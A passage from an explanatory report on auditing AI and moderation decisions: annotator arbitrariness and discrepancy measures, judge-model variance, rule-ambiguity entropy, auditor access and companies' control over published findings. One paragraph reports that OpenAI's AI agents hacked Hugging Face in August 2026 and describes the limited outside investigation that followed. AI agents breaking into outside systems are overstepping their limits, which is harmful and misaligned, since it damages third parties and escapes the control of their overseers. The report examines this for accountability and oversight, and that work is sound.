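| Consensus | At least one *p*꜀ is not 0, and no two have opposite signs | Follow the principles, which settle the answer |
| Conflict | At least two have opposite signs, so their product is −1 | Decide which principle should win |
| Indifference | Every *p*꜀ is 0 | Choose on grounds outside the principles |

Arbitrariness is how often an annotator opposes a consensus:

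arbitrariness = (consensus cases where the annotator prefers the other reply) / (consensus cases where the annotator states a preference).

A second measure, discrepancy, compares how two annotators rank the principles. Whenever principles *c* and *d* conflict, Buyl and colleagues record which of them the annotator's choice favors. From these results they calculate a weight *w* for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, so that the estimated chance of siding with *c* is

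1 / (1 + e^−(*w*꜀ − *w*ᵈ)).

The weights give each annotator a ranking, and the comparison is

discrepancy = (pairs of principles that the two annotators rank in opposite order) / (all pairs of principles).

Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order, so identical rankings score 0 and reversed ones score 1. Buyl and colleagues used 21 principles, which form 210 pairs. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, GPT-4o's discrepancy with the human annotators was 35%, so the two rankings put about 74 pairs in opposite order.

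Where the principles agreed, human labels opposed them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are not rates of annotator carelessness, because neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it and the researchers borrowed theirs from a separate project. An annotator could therefore score as arbitrary for ignoring a principle that nobody had asked them to apply. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests describing such cases as misreading or ignoring the text, but that description only fits annotators who had seen the principles.

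GPT-4o was also the reference judge of which reply each principle favored. Its arbitrariness was below 1% in both datasets, largely because the test compared it with itself. Some of the 28.9% may come from GPT-4o's mistakes. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a reply follows one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion.

The choice of judge model can greatly change a measured violation rate. *BMMS* (2026) had three judge models assess whether other models broke firm rules in their own specifications. On the same 40 tests, the most lenient judge found 9 violations by GPT-4o (22.5%) and the strictest found 17 (42.5%). The judges still ranked the tested models in nearly the same order on overall compliance. An auditor can therefore trust a ranking more than a single rate, and should report results from several judges.

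The way a company combines its principles is another decision point. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that weighed principles without a fixed rule with software that counted one vote for each of the same principles. The two methods chose the same reply only 73% of the time. Different models also agreed 73% of the time on which reply a principle favored, compared with a baseline of 81% for agreement within one model. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore be inconsistency rather than a different reading of the principle.

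He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to find out which rules leave the most open. Several judges decide whether a case complies with a rule, and the researchers calculate the entropy of their answers:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who gave answer *y*. With five judges, yes-or-no answers and logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. He and colleagues tried 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of them, at least one of five models dissented in more than half of the scenarios. The network's auditor could run its ban on "credible threats" through the same test before looking at any reviewer's decision. He and colleagues also use the measure to rewrite vague rules until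 the judges agree more often.

Disagreement among models can point to gaps in a rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put more than 300,000 dilemmas to twelve models. Violations of a developer's written specification were 5 to 13 times as common in the dilemmas where the models disagreed most. However, agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear, because models trained on similar data may share the same misreading.

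The auditor should also ask whether annotators are unsure or disagree with each other. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method by Chen and Zhang that measures the two separately. An annotator is often unsure because information is missing, in which case more context may help. If annotators are each confident but reach different answers, someone with authority over the policy has to choose between those answers.

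### Comparing the results with the description

Software made 20,000 of the month's 29,500 removals, or 68%, before anyone had read the posts, although the network's help page says that trained moderators make the final decision on threatening posts. Moderators approved the other 9,500 removals but caught only about 30% of planted errors. Another 9,000 posts that the moderators would have removed stayed up because of the operations manager's cut-off.

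The auditor should write a replacement that the evidence supports: "Software removes about two-thirds of the posts we take down as threats. Moderators review a further group, whose size depends on our review budget." The network might dislike the second sentence, but users can learn from it which decision affects the most posts. The auditor should also report what remains unknown after the tests, such as how many threats score below 0.6.

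### What auditors need and often lack

An outsider can collect descriptions of the process without help, but the company controls almost all the other evidence an audit needs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors of leading AI developers get secure access to governance records and staff interviews as well as the models. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and at the second, auditors rely less on the company's statements. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

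The access that auditors need depends on what they are testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments with small neural networks trained to act as auditors, which varied in what they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. More queries and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internal activity was decisive for detecting a developer that had presented the response to one input as the response to another. An audit of reviewers needs different records, but those also depend on what is being tested. Auditors can estimate an override rate from a sample of outcomes, but to detect a false log they need other evidence to check it against.

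OpenAI set narrow limits on an outside investigation in August 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, which makes the redactions less worrying. The fixed questions are a bigger obstacle to auditing decisions, because an auditor often learns which person or setting matters only after starting work.

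Companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one of them could take its secrets to a rival.

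*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the labs' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but new firms need its sign-off on their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

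A company with the right to sign off a report can use it to block an embarrassing conclusion as well as to prevent leaks, which it may reasonably fear. Anthropic's veto over METR's spring review would have allowed this, although the company did not use it. A better contract would let the company remove specific kinds of facts, require the auditor to mark every removal, and protect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive the full report.

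Companies that can choose their auditors can also refuse to be audited. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because METR couldn't do much of its work without the companies' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms, so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor.

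A company may stage its process even for an independent auditor. Suppose the network's reviewers took a median of 12 seconds per post in the three months before the audit and 31 seconds during it. The company may have hired more reviewers or told reviewers to be more careful while the auditor was watching. Before testing anyone, the auditor should obtain the logs from a past period, chosen without warning. The auditor can then use test accounts to submit posts through the ordinary app, so that neither the reviewers nor their managers know which posts are tests. This may break the network's terms of use, which is one reason auditors need legal protection for work done in good faith.

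The auditor can also compare the logs with records that the company can't easily rewrite, such as the notices that users received and the contractor's bills for reviewers' hours. Goyal and colleagues reason that faking many layers of a model's internal activity is harder than faking one answer. Similarly, a company would find it harder to falsify the logs, notices and bills consistently than to alter one of them. If the company's logs are the only evidence for a finding, the auditor should say so beside it.
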